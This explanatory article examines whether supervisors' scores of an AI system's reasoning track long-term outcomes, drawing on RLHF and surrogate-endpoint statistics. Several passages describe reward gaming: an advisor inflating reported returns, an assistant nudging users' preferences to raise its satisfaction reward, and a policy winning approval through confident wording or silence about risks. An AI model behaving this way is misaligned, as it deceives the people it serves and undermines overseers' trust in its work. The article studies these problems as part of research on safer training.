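# Whether process-based feedback tracks long-term outcomes that are never directly observed

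## What process-based feedback is and why outcomes go unobserved

Process-based feedback is a training signal based on an assessment of an AI system's steps, plan or reasoning, made without using the results that followed. Outcome-based feedback is a training signal computed from those results. A developer who trains a system to solve equations can check the answers and reward the right ones. But a developer who trains a system to advise a company on new products, or a health ministry on vaccines, usually cannot check the long-term outcome (the distant result that people care about), because it lies years away, costs too much to measure or never becomes visible. An expert can still read the advice and judge whether it is sound. How well such judgements track the long-term outcome is an open question, and whether they still track it after developers have trained a system on them is a harder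 one.

### How a language model learns from rewards

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then adjust its behaviour in further stages. Many of these use reinforcement learning: the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, say 65°F. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of a 70°F target, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule by which the thermostat chooses its action in each state. At first it flips the heater at random, and after many trials it settles on something like "on below 70, off otherwise". In symbols, training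 searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at time $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

In the standard set-up for language models, the model itself is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. The difficulty is the reward, since no thermometer measures the quality of a response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets round this in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions at all. They then show people different responses to the same prompt, record which ones they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score an evaluator would give. If $r(x, y)$ is its score for response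 $y$ to prompt $x$, the reward model treats

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

as the probability that a person chooses $y_c$ and rejects $y_r$ (the function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1), and training pushes this probability up for the choices people actually made. Finally the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model. The reward model only approximates what people want, and training too hard against it leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising and the outcome no longer improves.

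An automatic check can often replace the reward model in mathematics and programming. The language model attempts each question several times, training makes the correct attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats over the same questions.

### One advisor, two training signals

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun contrast process-based and outcome-based systems in a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation. One of their examples is a system that advises businesses on trades, product launches and hires. The outcome-based version resembles MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data or hard-coded rules. Its developers would train it on business returns, so it would learn to favour actions that look good in hindsight. The process-based version would imitate actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools to help evaluate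 them thoroughly.

Suppose the advisor recommends launching a product. With outcome-based feedback, the developer waits for the returns and turns them into a reward. With process-based feedback, the supervisor scores the demand estimate, the costings and the reasoning about competitors the week they are written, without using sales figures. Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe a mixed design, which imitates human choices made before the outcome is known but uses a predictor of long-term returns to choose among options that look about equally good. They expect most real systems to fall somewhere between purely process-based and purely outcome-based.

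The names vary. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) has "process supervision" and "outcome supervision", and *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives that pair a formal definition. Write $\tau$ for the full record of what a system did and $R$ for the final result. Under outcome supervision the learner receives

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}} = \{(\tau^{(i)}, R^{(i)})\}_{i=1}^{n},$$

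which is to say every step and the result, but no label for whether any particular step was right. Process supervision adds such a label to each step, and labels at every $k$-th step give a scale between the two. A process reward model is a reward model that scores each step of a piece of reasoning, usually after training on labels of this kind.

These definitions classify feedback by which parts of a response are labelled, but when outcomes are unobserved, the source of the labels matters more. As Lambert points out, developers can label a step by letting the model continue from that point and recording how the continuations end. Each label applies to a single step, but producing it requires seeing outcomes. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, observe that human raters can do the same thing by judging a step by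 how it turned out rather than on its own merits. A supervisor who waited for the sales figures and then went back to mark each paragraph of the launch plan would be giving outcome-based feedback, one paragraph at a time. Conversely, a rater who prefers one piece of business advice to another before anyone has acted on either is giving process-based feedback with respect to the returns, even if the rating covers the whole response. This is because a final business recommendation, unlike the final answer to a maths problem, is part of the process rather than the outcome.

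Even judging a step directly involves a forecast. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to flag a step if its content was wrong, or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. The annotators had a reference solution in front of them, but a supervisor reading a launch plan has to guess whether a step will prevent the plan from succeeding.

### Ought's case for supervising process

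Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for preferring process-based feedback. The first is that it works where outcomes are unavailable. They want AI to help with multi-decade forecasting, government policy, institutional planning and AI safety research, where they say gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Outcome data are plentiful for tasks with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. Stuhlmüller and Byun fear that if developers can train only on outcomes, AI will become better at these quick tasks than at forecasting, policy, planning and safety research.

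Uesato and colleagues' other reason for using process-based feedback is that a system trained without an outcome measure cannot game one. An advisor rewarded for reported returns can do well by finding good products or by making the accounts look better than they are. They give the similar example of an assistant trained on its users' total satisfaction, which could raise its reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own, a later change in users' preferences does not increase the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not select for causing such changes. The nudging may still happen by accident. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues listed this argument among those that nobody had yet tested empirically.

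Process-based feedback removes the accounts as a target for gaming, but the supervisor's approval remains one, and a plan can win approval by being persuasive. Some experiments have tested how far training on approval given before outcomes are known avoids this problem.

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a precursor to process-based feedback called "approval-directed agents". Such an agent takes the action its human overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length, whereas a goal-directed agent takes the action it expects to produce the best result.

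Where returns are easy to observe, a company has good reason to train on them. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system end to end nearly always does better on any single metric, and a reader who commented on the Ought essay doubted that the people maintaining a process-based system would resist the pressure to train it this way. If that is right, process-based feedback will survive mainly where outcome feedback is unavailable, and that unavailability is the main argument for using it.

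Both arguments depend on someone being able to split a long task into short steps that make sense on their own and that people can judge on their own. Stuhlmüller and Byun call finding such a split the fundamental problem to solve. Their example is whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The steps are to clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each one is a randomised trial on similar people with an acceptable risk of bias, discard those that fail, and combine the rest. A reviewer can check each step without learning what effect the supplements had. They also point out that people already trust a lot of work because of the process behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment plan and its modules were well understood. But that understanding came largely from tests, so the engineers had observed outcomes for the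 parts, though not for the whole telescope. It is much less clear which parts of a thirty-year policy forecast could be tested in this way.

Recent work on language models suggests that the premise holds unevenly. According to *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026), a passage of long-form writing has no unique correct version, so developers must first decide how large a segment to score and then score its quality without a standard of correctness. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded models only for their final verdict on a piece of work and then tested whether they had become better at locating its first error. On agent tasks, where the work under review is a series of actions, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, a smaller and less even gain than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that agents often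 fail because they leave something out, gather too little evidence or explore to no purpose, and these failures may not show up as a clearly invalid step. The business advisor faces the same problem. If a launch plan never addresses whether the regulator will allow the product, every paragraph can still be sound, and a reviewer who scores each paragraph separately would miss the omission.

### Delayed, too costly, or never seen

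Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process-based feedback elsewhere. The reason a measure is missing determines whether anyone can ever check the process judgements against actual outcomes.

Sometimes the outcome is only delayed. The returns on a new product may take ten years to come in, by which time the developer will have replaced the model that recommended it. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes such judgments as an extreme case, with slow feedback on accuracy and few usable short-term stand-ins for the long-run result. Researchers can still test whether expert scores track delayed outcomes by having experts score ten-year-old plans blind and comparing the scores with what happened, provided that the old link between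 plan and result still holds. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that a single reward at the end of a task becomes sparser and noisier per step as the task lengthens, so developers look for step-level scores even when the outcome does arrive.

In other cases the outcome exists but is too expensive to measure routinely. A company knows its revenue, but finding out what one hire added to a whole department's work would take a separate study. Uesato and colleagues give an example from AI, asking how anyone would determine whether a system had influenced its users' preferences. In these cases, developers can partly remedy the problem by measuring the true outcome in a small random audit sample and checking whether the process-based scores still track it.

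The hardest outcomes to measure are those that no one can ever observe. *The Paradox of Disease Prevention* (Fineberg, 2013) lists the invisibility of success as one of the obstacles to prevention. *How is the economic assessment of vaccines performed today?*, the second article in a series on vaccine economics, contrasts vaccination with drug treatment, which improves a patient's symptoms. After a successful vaccination, ideally nothing happens, which raises the question of how to measure the gain. In the usual notation, $Y_1$ is the outcome if someone acts and $Y_0$ is the outcome if they do not. The effect of acting is $Y_1 - Y_0$, but we can only ever observe one of the two outcomes.

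With many similar cases, a randomised trial can estimate the average effect by comparing groups, as in vaccine trials. A one-off policy choice has no second group. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) gives the example of a national mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Asking forecasters for the death toll with and without a mandate does not isolate its effect, because high mortality also makes a mandate more likely. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths in the scenarios with a mandate. Similarly, if the business advisor recommends against a launch and the company drops it, there are no returns to observe. An advisor trained on returns therefore learns only from the projects that went ahead and gets no outcome-based feedback on its advice against the others.

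### Three questions about the link

Let $S$ be the score a supervisor gives a plan before seeing its results, and let $Y$ be the long-term outcome, such as the return after ten years. $S$ is a surrogate, a short-term measure used in place of a long-term outcome. The question of whether $S$ "tracks" $Y$ can mean any of three things.

1. Association: among plans from the same source, do those with a higher $S$ tend to have a higher $Y$?
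2. Effect: if somebody changes the plans in a way that raises $S$, does $Y$ rise as well?
3. Training: if a developer starts from a policy $\pi_0$ and trains it on $S$ to obtain $\pi_S$, is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}[Y]$ greater than $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y]$, and does $S$ still go with $Y$ among the new plans?

Process scores can correlate with long-term outcomes even when raising a score doesn't improve the outcome. Suppose large firms employ people who write polished plans, and also earn steadier returns for unrelated reasons. Supervisors' scores will then correlate with returns across firms, but polishing a small firm's plan will raise its score without increasing its sales. Even if some changes, such as adding an honest analysis of competitors, raise both the score and the returns, training a policy on the score may not improve returns. Over thousands of rounds, the policy will use any change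 that raises the score, and confident wording or silence about an awkward risk may raise it more easily than better analysis.

Each question needs different evidence. A study that compares experts' ratings of plans with later results measures association. To learn about effects, researchers need interventions, preferably randomised, with both $S$ and $Y$ recorded. Statisticians have worked out when $S$ alone would be enough. Their central requirement, the surrogacy condition, is that once $S$ is known, knowing the intervention does not help predict $Y$. Answering the training question requires training a model and then measuring $Y$, but developers lack that measurement in the cases that make process-based feedback attractive. Researchers therefore mostly study the training question in cases where $Y$ is available and they can withhold it from training.

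Mathematics is the most common setting for this research because a computer can check the final answer immediately, but it may also be unusually favourable to process-based feedback. OpenAI reported in 2023 that process supervision outperformed outcome supervision in mathematics, but said it was unknown how broadly the result would generalise. Uesato and colleagues had already said they expected process-based and outcome-based feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step in a maths problem usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, unwanted behaviour such as manipulating a user can improve the measured outcome.

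## When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term outcome

Medical researchers faced the problem of missing outcomes long before AI developers did. A cancer trial that waits for deaths can take a decade, so doctors would like to judge a drug by whether it shrinks tumours. The statistical theory of when they can do this applies to process-based feedback with little change. Let $Z$ be the intervention, with $Z=1$ for plans from a business advisor whose training the developer has changed and $Z=0$ for plans from the unchanged advisor. As before, $S$ is the supervisor's score and $Y$ is the long-term outcome.

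### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, defined a surrogate by what a researcher may conclude from it. A valid test of whether the intervention affects $S$ must also be a valid test of whether it affects $Y$. If $f$ stands for a probability distribution, this means

$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(Y \mid Z) = f(Y).$$

Checking this directly would take many experiments that record all three quantities, so statisticians work with four criteria instead:

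1. The intervention changes the surrogate: $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$.
2. The intervention changes the outcome: $f(Y \mid Z) \neq f(Y)$.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are related: $f(Y \mid S) \neq f(Y)$.
4. Once we know the surrogate, the intervention tells us nothing more about the outcome: $f(Y \mid S, Z) = f(Y \mid S)$.

The fourth criterion is the surrogacy condition, and most of the theory rests on it. To see why, write the distribution of outcomes as an average over the possible scores:

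$$f(Y \mid Z) = \int f(Y \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS = \int f(Y \mid S)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS.$$

The second step uses criterion 4. After it, $Z$ appears only in the distribution of scores, so a training change that doesn't affect that distribution can't affect the distribution of outcomes. It is less certain that a change that doesn't affect outcomes also leaves scores unaffected. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) explain in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* that the criteria match Prentice's definition exactly only when $S$ and $Y$ are both binary.

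The criteria are also hard to apply. Criterion 2 requires a demonstrated effect on the outcome, and a researcher who has one no longer needs a surrogate. Criterion 4 requires that $Z$ make no difference to $Y$ once $S$ is known. Researchers usually test this by predicting $Y$ from $S$ and $Z$ together and checking that $Z$ makes no significant difference, but a small study will often find no significant difference even when $Z$ matters. In 1992 Freedman and colleagues suggested estimating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate accounts for. When Buyse and colleagues calculated it for two large ovarian cancer trials, they got 1.34, although a proportion cannot exceed 1. According to *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, a marker may also meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another.

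A strong correlation between $S$ and $Y$ establishes only criterion 3, that higher-scoring plans do better. Testing criterion 4 requires comparing plans that have the same score but come from different advisors. Suppose every plan from the unchanged advisor returns exactly $0.2S$ and every plan from the changed advisor returns $0.2S - 0.5$. The correlation is perfect within each group, but a plan that scores 7 returns 1.4 from the unchanged advisor and 0.9 from the changed one. The same gap exists at every score, so the surrogacy condition always fails.

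### How an improvement in the score can make the outcome worse

Arrows from cause to effect show how this can happen. Here $U$ is something that nobody has recorded.

$$
\begin{array}{ll}
Z \to S \to Y & \text{the surrogacy condition holds}\\[4pt]
Z \to S \to Y, \quad Z \to Y & \text{an effect bypasses the surrogate}\\[4pt]
Z \to S \to Y, \quad S \leftarrow U \to Y & \text{surrogate and outcome share a hidden cause}
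\end{array}
$$

Take the bypass first, with the numbers above. The developer changes the advisor's training, and the average score for its reasoning steps rises from 6 to 7. Each point is worth +0.2 in the long run (in percentage points of annual return, say). The change also makes the advisor favour projects whose risks appear only after several years. This costs 0.5 and has no effect on the score. The total effect is

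$$\underbrace{0.2 \times 1}_{\text{through the score}} \; - \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{around it}} = -0.3.$$

The training change improved the score, but returns fell even though better scores do improve returns. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. Nothing in the supervisor's records would reveal it, and a study of old plans would confirm that each point adds 0.2 to returns. The change would have to raise the score by 2.5 points to break even. Similar cases have occurred in medicine, including two harmful heart drugs that the US regulator approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats.

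A hidden common cause can break the surrogacy condition even when no effect bypasses the score. Let $U$ be the quality of a client's own records, which goes with both higher-scoring plans and higher returns. Suppose the score is $S = U + Z$, where $Z$ is 1 for the changed advisor and 0 for the unchanged one, and the return is $Y = 0.2U$. Raising the score then adds nothing to returns, although among the unchanged advisor's plans an extra point still goes with an extra 0.2. If both advisors write a plan that scores 7, the unchanged advisor's client has records rated 7 and an expected return of 1.4, while the changed advisor's client has records rated 6 and an expected return of 1.2. Knowing which advisor wrote the plan therefore helps predict the return, which criterion 4 forbids. Assigning clients to advisors at random does not help, because it balances $U$ between the advisors but not between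 high and low scores.

Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, consider it very common on streaming platforms for another factor to affect both short-term viewing and long-term retention. For example, people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so an estimate based on viewing exaggerates the long-term benefit of anything that increases viewing. In a more extreme case they describe, a new feature greatly increases viewing among people who were never going to cancel but slightly reduces it among people who were close to cancelling, so total viewing rises while retention falls.

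The same thing can happen to the advisor. Suppose half of its clients are large firms, whose returns don't change with better plans, and half are small firms, where each point adds 0.4 to returns. The training change raises the scores of plans for large firms by 3 and lowers those for small firms by 1. On average, the score rises by 1 and a point adds 0.2 to returns, as in the first example. But the average effect on returns is $\tfrac12(3 \times 0) + \tfrac12(-1 \times 0.4) = -0.2$.

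### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Chen and colleagues concluded that the sign of an intervention's effect on the outcome cannot be predicted from the signs of its effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the outcome. They called measures that avoid this paradox "consistent" or "strictly consistent" surrogates, and worked out when a surrogate qualifies. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave sufficient conditions for avoiding the paradox, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates as questions. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route outside the surrogate? Might a common cause explain the link between surrogate and outcome (confounding)? Might the treatment move the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate matters? If the answer to all three is "probably not", the surrogate is safer to use, though the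 answers are a matter of judgement.

There are also conditions that data can contradict. Assume that the developer assigns $Z$ at random, and write $m(s,z)$ for the average outcome among plans with score $s$ from advisor $z$. Suppose that

- for every threshold $s$, the changed advisor's plans exceed it at least as often: $P(S>s \mid Z=1) \geq P(S>s \mid Z=0)$;
- $m(s,0)$ never falls as $s$ rises;
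- at every score, the changed advisor's plans do at least as well: $m(s,1) \geq m(s,0)$.

Then the change cannot lower the average outcome, because

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z{=}1] = \mathbb{E}[m(S,1) \mid Z{=}1] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[m(S,0) \mid Z{=}1] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[m(S,0) \mid Z{=}0] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z{=}0].$$

The first inequality uses the third condition, and the second inequality uses the other two. In the bypass example, $m(s,1)$ is always 0.5 below $m(s,0)$, so the third condition fails. In the example of large and small firms, if every plan started with a score of 6, half of them now score 5, so the first condition fails even though the average has risen. The conditions are stricter than necessary, because the example with client records also violates the third one, although the change does no harm there.

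*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) likewise offers criteria that are testable because they involve only observed data. But $m(s,1)$ requires outcomes from the changed advisor, which a developer does not yet have for the latest training change. The developer can check the conditions for past changes whose outcomes are known, and must then argue that the latest change is similar.

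### Deriving the surrogate index

Even a surrogate that gets the sign right does not give the size of the long-term effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate it by combining two sets of data, neither of which would be enough alone. In the experimental sample (E), researchers know who received the intervention and what the short-term measures were, but the long-term outcome has not arrived. In the observational sample (O), they know the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but not the intervention. For the advisor, E could be a current randomised comparison of the two versions, and O an archive of ten-year-old plans that supervisors score blind and match to actual returns. Let $X$ stand for whatever was known about each client beforehand. The surrogate index is the expected outcome given the short-term measures, learned from the archive:

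$$\mu_O(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X, O].$$

The quantity of interest is $\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid E]$, the average effect of the changed advisor on clients in the experiment. The derivation replaces unobservable quantities with observable ones, one assumption at a time.

Randomisation makes the two groups of clients comparable, so the effect is a difference between group averages:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z{=}1, E] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z{=}0, E].$$

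Nobody has observed either average. But each is also the average, over the scores and clients in its group, of the outcome expected at that score:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z{=}z, E] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X, Z{=}z, E]\,\big|\, Z{=}z, E\,\big].$$

The surrogacy condition allows us to drop $Z$ from the inner expectation, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X, E]$. This still refers to outcomes in the experiment. The comparability condition, that the relation between surrogate and outcome is the same in both samples, allows us to replace $E$ with $O$ there and gives $\mu_O(S,X)$. Therefore

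$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu_O(S,X) \mid Z{=}1, E] - \mathbb{E}[\mu_O(S,X) \mid Z{=}0, E],$$

and both terms can be computed from the data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both conditions as forms of invariance, surrogacy between the treated and control groups and comparability between the new experiment and the older data.

When the relation is linear, the formula is a weighted sum. Suppose supervisors score a plan's evidence and its costings separately, and in the archive each extra point for evidence is associated with 0.15 more in returns and each extra point for costings with 0.05 more. If the training change raises evidence scores by 1 and lowers costings scores by 2, the estimated long-term effect is $0.15 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-2) = 0.05$. The weights come from the archived relation between each score and returns, so nobody has to decide by intuition how much costings matter.

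Using several measures also makes the surrogacy condition more plausible. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser that uses clicks to predict purchases. In past data on informative advertisements, clicks and purchases are correlated. A clickbait advertisement gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the prediction fails. Adding the time visitors spend on the site should reduce the error, since clickbait raises clicks much more than time. A process score that rates evidence, costings and risks separately could help in the same way, provided that the new behaviour affects at least one of those ratings.

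The index also requires overlap, which means that the scores in the experiment must occur in the archive. If the changed advisor produces plans that score 9.5 and no archived plan scored above 8, the index has to extrapolate.

When all the assumptions hold, an estimate based on the index can be more precise than one based on the outcomes themselves, because the index replaces each noisy outcome with an expected value. But Athey and colleagues prove that together their assumptions have no testable implications. Neither sample includes both the intervention and the outcome for the same case, so any pattern in the data is consistent with the assumptions.

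### What happens when an assumption fails

The error has an exact form. Let $e$ be the share of plans in the experiment that come from the changed advisor, and let $\rho(S)$ be the probability that a plan with score $S$ is one of them. Leaving out $X$ for brevity, the true effect minus the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(m(S,1)-m(S,0)\big)\frac{\rho(S)(1-\rho(S))}{e(1-e)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(\mu_E(S)-\mu_O(S)\big)\frac{\rho(S)-e}{e(1-e)}\right],$$

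where $\mu_E(S)$ is the average outcome at score $S$ in the experiment. The first term is the bias from a failure of surrogacy, and it grows with the gap between the two advisors' outcomes at the same score. The second is the bias from a failure of comparability. It is small when the intervention hardly moves the surrogate, since $\rho(S)$ then stays close to $e$ at every score.

In the bypass example, if the archive contains only plans from the unchanged advisor, then $\mu_O(S) = 0.2S$ and the index predicts a gain of 0.2. The true effect is −0.3, so the two error terms must add up to −0.5. Their shares depend on how much the two advisors' scores overlap. If the scores overlap almost entirely, nearly all of the error comes from the surrogacy term. As they move apart, $\rho(S)$ approaches 0 or 1 and the error shifts to the comparability term. So a training change that greatly raises the score,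 which is what a developer usually wants, also makes the estimate depend most heavily on the archived relationship between score and outcome still holding.

Some interventions are designed to continue after researchers measure the surrogate. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) distinguishes a treatment that ends, such as a training course, from one that continues, such as a daily medicine or a permanent change to a website. Most deployed AI systems are continuing treatments. If a company uses the changed advisor for ten years, the advice it gets in year five affects its returns directly, and no score from the first quarter can account for that. The paper shows that, for a continuing treatment, the surrogate index estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when researchers measure the surrogate.

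### Repairs for hidden common causes

Extra data can sometimes solve the problem of a hidden common cause. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) keeps the two-sample design but adds two kinds of indirect measure of the hidden factor $U$. In a job-training study, $U$ might be ability or motivation. A test score from before the programme reflects ability and is unaffected by the training or by early employment. A survey of confidence after the programme reflects motivation, and should add no information about later earnings once we know a person's ability, motivation and early employment history.

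One such measure would not be enough, because adjusting for a noisy test score removes only part of the influence of ability, and the rest still distorts the relation between surrogate and outcome. With a second measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, researchers can work out how much of the test score is noise and correct for it. Hung and Chen use the two measures to build a function that predicts the long-term outcome from the surrogate and the test score, then average its predictions in the experiment, as with the ordinary index. On data from the US Job Corps programme, their estimates came close to the experimental results in designs where the ordinary index was biased. For the business advisor, an audit of a client's records from before the engagement could serve the same purpose as the test score.

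Even with this repair, Hung and Chen have to assume that the intervention affects the outcome only through the surrogate, because the intervention and the outcome never appear in the same sample. They also have to assume that the test score relates to ability in the same way in both samples.

A company that has run many randomised experiments can use a different method. Bibaut and colleagues start from past experiments in which the long-term outcomes have arrived. Randomisation balances the hidden cause between the arms of each experiment, so differences in average outcome between arms reflect what the experiments did. They look for a function $h$ of the short-term measures whose average matches the average outcome in every past arm $A$:

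$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y - h(S) \mid A\,] = 0.$$

For a new intervention, the average of $h(S)$ then predicts the average outcome. But most experiments barely move the metrics, and with a limited number of users per arm, the hidden cause is never perfectly balanced between arms. An arm that happens to get people with more free time will have higher viewing and higher retention. Running more experiments of the same size doesn't remove this bias. Bibaut and colleagues therefore split each arm at random and relate the short-term measures in one part to the outcomes in another, so that chance differences in the measures are unrelated to chance differences in the outcomes.

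The method in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) can even allow for some bypassing, if the short-term data reflect the bypassing effect richly enough. It needs a single function $h$ that works for all the past experiments and for the new one. The paper shows that such a function exists if the surrogate and the hidden cause make separate, additive contributions to the outcome. The example of large and small firms does not meet this condition, because the value of a point depends on the size of the firm.

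### Trial-level surrogacy

All these methods try to justify a prediction by reasoning about causes. The alternative is to check how well effects on the surrogate have predicted effects on the outcome in past trials. This relationship is called trial-level surrogacy. Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, and Buyse and colleagues developed ways to measure it using data from many trials.

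The method of Buyse and colleagues has two stages. In each trial $i$, they compare the treated and control groups to estimate the effect $\alpha_i$ on the surrogate and the effect $\beta_i$ on the outcome. They then treat the pairs $(\alpha_i, \beta_i)$ as draws from a common distribution, with means $\alpha$ and $\beta$, variances $d_{aa}$ and $d_{bb}$, and covariance $d_{ab}$. In the simplest version,

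$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{d_{ab}^2}{d_{aa}\, d_{bb}}.$$

This is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that effects on the surrogate can predict. In a new trial with an effect $\alpha_0$ on the surrogate, the predicted effect on the outcome is

$$\beta + \frac{d_{ab}}{d_{aa}}(\alpha_0 - \alpha),$$

and the variance left around this prediction is $d_{bb}(1 - R^2_{\text{trial}})$. A separate figure, $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$, measures how closely surrogate and outcome agree among individual patients after allowing for the treatment and the trial.

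A surrogate can do well on this measure and still be subject to the paradox. Suppose a developer tried many training changes, each of which did the same 0.5 of hidden harm, so that $\beta_i = 0.2\alpha_i - 0.5$. Then $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ equals 1, and the developer can use the formula to predict the paradox, since it correctly gives a 0.3 drop in returns for a change with $\alpha_i = 1$. If the hidden harm instead varies between changes, with a standard deviation of 0.2 against a standard deviation of 1 for $\alpha_i$, then $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ falls to 0.5. A developer should therefore look at the whole fitted line, including its intercept, as well as the $R^2$.

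In advanced ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues found an $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of 0.94 between treatment effects on time to disease progression and effects on survival. In macular degeneration, an eye disease, the value was 0.69 between effects on sight at six months and at one year. They judged this too low for the six-month test to be a reliable surrogate, even though both tests measured the same thing only six months apart.

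These estimates need data from many trials. Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials, so they treated individual hospitals as separate trials to reach 50 units. A model that estimates the spread of true effects separately from the noise gave a similar $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of 0.95, but its standard error was 0.098, compared with 0.017 for the simpler method. In their simulations with little variation between trials, the fitting procedure succeeded 98% of the time with 50 trials and 44% of the time with ten. Varied trials also help, because if the relation between effects holds across different patients and treatments, there is more reason to expect it to hold for the next treatment.

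Few AI developers could assemble 50 training changes with known long-term outcomes. But *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), the report of a workshop on experiments in digital services, concludes that longer-running experiments are immensely valuable for evaluating a surrogate, even if a company can run only a few, and that nothing substitutes for a well-run one.

### When nobody ever observes the outcome

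The methods so far all rely on outcome data for some relevant cases, such as the archive or the past trials. Such data may not exist for a thirty-year policy or a one-off decision with no comparison group. Researchers then have no $\mu_O$ for the surrogate index and no $\beta_i$ for trial-level surrogacy, and a developer cannot take an audit sample. Researchers can still use several substitutes, but each one adds an assumption that cannot be tested without the missing outcomes.

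The most direct substitute is to learn the relation between score and outcome on similar tasks with known results. A developer might use product launches from five years ago to calibrate the scoring of long-term policy advice. This assumes that different kinds of task are comparable, which is a much stronger assumption than that two groups of clients are. Developers can test part of it, for example by learning the relation on product launches and checking whether it holds for hiring decisions. Athey and colleagues propose a public "library" that catalogues, across many studies, the smallest set of short-term measures that matched each long-term outcome. If the same set keeps working in varied settings, it is more plausible that it will work in a new one. But every entry comes from a setting where the outcome was eventually observed, and outcomes that nobody can observe may well differ systematically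 from those.

Researchers can also shorten the horizon, by measuring returns after one year and projecting them forward to year ten. Tran and colleagues do this without any surrogacy condition. They use a short experiment to learn how a system moves from one state to the next with and without the treatment, and then apply those steps repeatedly. If $q(s,a)$ is the total discounted value of starting in state $s$ and keeping treatment $a$ in place, then

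$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid s,a] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\,q(s',a) \mid s,a\,],$$

where $y$ is this period's result, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The price is a pair of assumptions about time. The recorded state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future, and the treatment must go on changing the system in the way it did during the experiment. Small errors accumulate quickly. If 90% of an initial gain of 1 survives each quarter, the undiscounted gains eventually add up to 10. At 95% they add up to 20, and one quarter of data may not distinguish the two. Researchers can hold back the later part of an experiment and check whether the earlier part predicts it, but this tests the dynamics only up to the last observed date.

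In a simulation, the developer can try both courses of action on the same case and observe both $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, which is impossible in reality. This adds the assumption that the simulator includes every route by which the action affects the outcome, even those the process score misses. Someone who overlooked the slow risks in the bypass example when designing the score probably left them out of the simulator too. Simulations are more trustworthy for testing methods than for testing advice. For instance, Bibaut and colleagues compared estimators on artificial data from 45 to 2,000 experimental arms, where they knew the right answer because they had written the equation for $Y$. Such a test shows whether an estimator works when the outcome follows that equation.

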